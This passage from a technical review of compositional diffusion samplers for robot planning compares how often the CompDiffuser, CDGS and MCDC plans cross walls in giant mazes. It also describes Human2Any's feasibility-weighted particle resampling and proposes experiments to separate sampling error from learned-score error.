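Before the robot moved, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the first plan passed through walls. They checked the segments separately and then the joined path, which shows whether joining the segments caused the failure.

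| Giant maze | Sampler | All segments avoid walls (%) | Only the joined path hits a wall (%) | Joined path avoids walls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | CompDiffuser | 73.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| Point robot | CDGS | 56.0 | 1.0 | 55.0 |
| Point robot | MCDC | 90.4 | 5.6 | 84.8 |
| Four-legged robot | CompDiffuser | 36.4 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| Four-legged robot | CDGS | 87.6 | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Four-legged robot | MCDC | 85.8 | 3.2 | 85.2 |

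The point robot's results partly fit the diagnosis. With CompDiffuser, 22.8% of plans consisted of valid segments that failed only when joined, and MCDC reduced this to 5.6%. For the four-legged robot, about 64% of CompDiffuser's plans contained a segment that hit a wall, and only 10% failed because of the join. Most of MCDC's improvement for that robot came from better segments.

Conflicts between neighbours could still be the original cause, because a segment connecting two incompatible neighbours may cross a wall itself, as in the nine-segment example. The results in the table do not distinguish such conflicts from errors in the learned scores. MCDC cannot create movements that the network never learned, but it may keep segments away from regions where the network is unreliable.

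### One score for the whole motion

When the parts of a task come from different models, a sampler can evaluate them by how well they work together. In *Human2Any*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one diffusion model on human videos to generate the relative motion of two objects, such as a cup tilting over a bowl. A second model, trained on simulated grasps, generates grasps for a particular robot. A grasp and a pouring motion can each be plausible, yet together force the robot's wrist into an obstacle.

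The sampler works with a group of particles, each containing a noisy version of every segment. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean segments, assembles them into a full robot motion and calculates a feasibility score $S$ from reachability, collisions and other constraints. It then copies or discards whole particles according to weights proportional to $e^{\beta S}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the selection.

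The target distribution is the product of the separate segment densities and the probability that the whole motion is feasible. Apart from feasibility, the model treats the segments as independent, so it loses any other preference linking a grasp to a later movement. The resampling resembles the Feynman-Kac correctors described earlier, but its weights come from an external check of the assembled motion rather than from the difference between two densities.

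Cheng and colleagues compared resampling with rejection sampling, which uses the same trained models but generates complete segments independently and discards combinations that fail the check. In simulated layouts like those in training, the average success rate was 59% with rejection sampling and 63% with resampling. In new layouts, the rates were 55% and 71%. The gain in new layouts came from pouring (52% to 80%) and hanging a mug (40% to 60%), while the rate for preparing a table was 72% with both methods. In one familiar table layout, resampling lowered the rate from 66% to 56%.

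The full system succeeded in 24 of 30 trials on a real robot arm, and in 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 trials on two tasks with a humanoid. The trials on the arm compared it with other complete systems, so they do not measure the effect of resampling.

Barbano, Denker and colleagues (*CMAD*, 2026) argue more generally that the behaviour a user wants may not be a product or average of the pretrained densities. They train extra steering terms for several diffusion models at once, with an objective defined on the combined output. They tested this on images of digits, with each model drawing one horizontal stripe, so the test demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence about robots.

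### What success after execution can separate

The maze comparisons are further evidence that sampling errors matter outside small artificial distributions. CompDiffuser and MCDC use the same network and differ only in their starting noise, but more of MCDC's plans avoid walls and more of its runs reach the goal. Replanning does not explain the difference, because without it MCDC still raised the success rate in the giant maze from 52.6% to 60.6% for the point robot and from 28.4% to 42.8% for the four-legged robot.

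With MCDC, the share of the four-legged robot's plans that avoided walls rose by 57 percentage points, but its success rate without replanning rose by only 14. At least two-fifths of the runs with MCDC must have failed even though the plan avoided the walls, perhaps because the robot could not follow the planned steps.

None of these experiments varies how strongly the parts depend on each other in the training data. For policies, a researcher could train two pairs of networks with the same design and the same number of demonstrations per network. The networks in one pair would train on the same demonstrations, while those in the other pair would train on separate sets. If correlated errors limit the gain from averaging, averaging with equal weights should help the pair trained on separate sets more.

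For segments, researchers can replace the learned scores with exact ones, because the score of a finite set of recorded segments with added noise can be computed directly as a weighted sum over those segments. Counting the plans that still cross walls at the joins would then separate sampling error from estimation error, as in the tests on artificial distributions.
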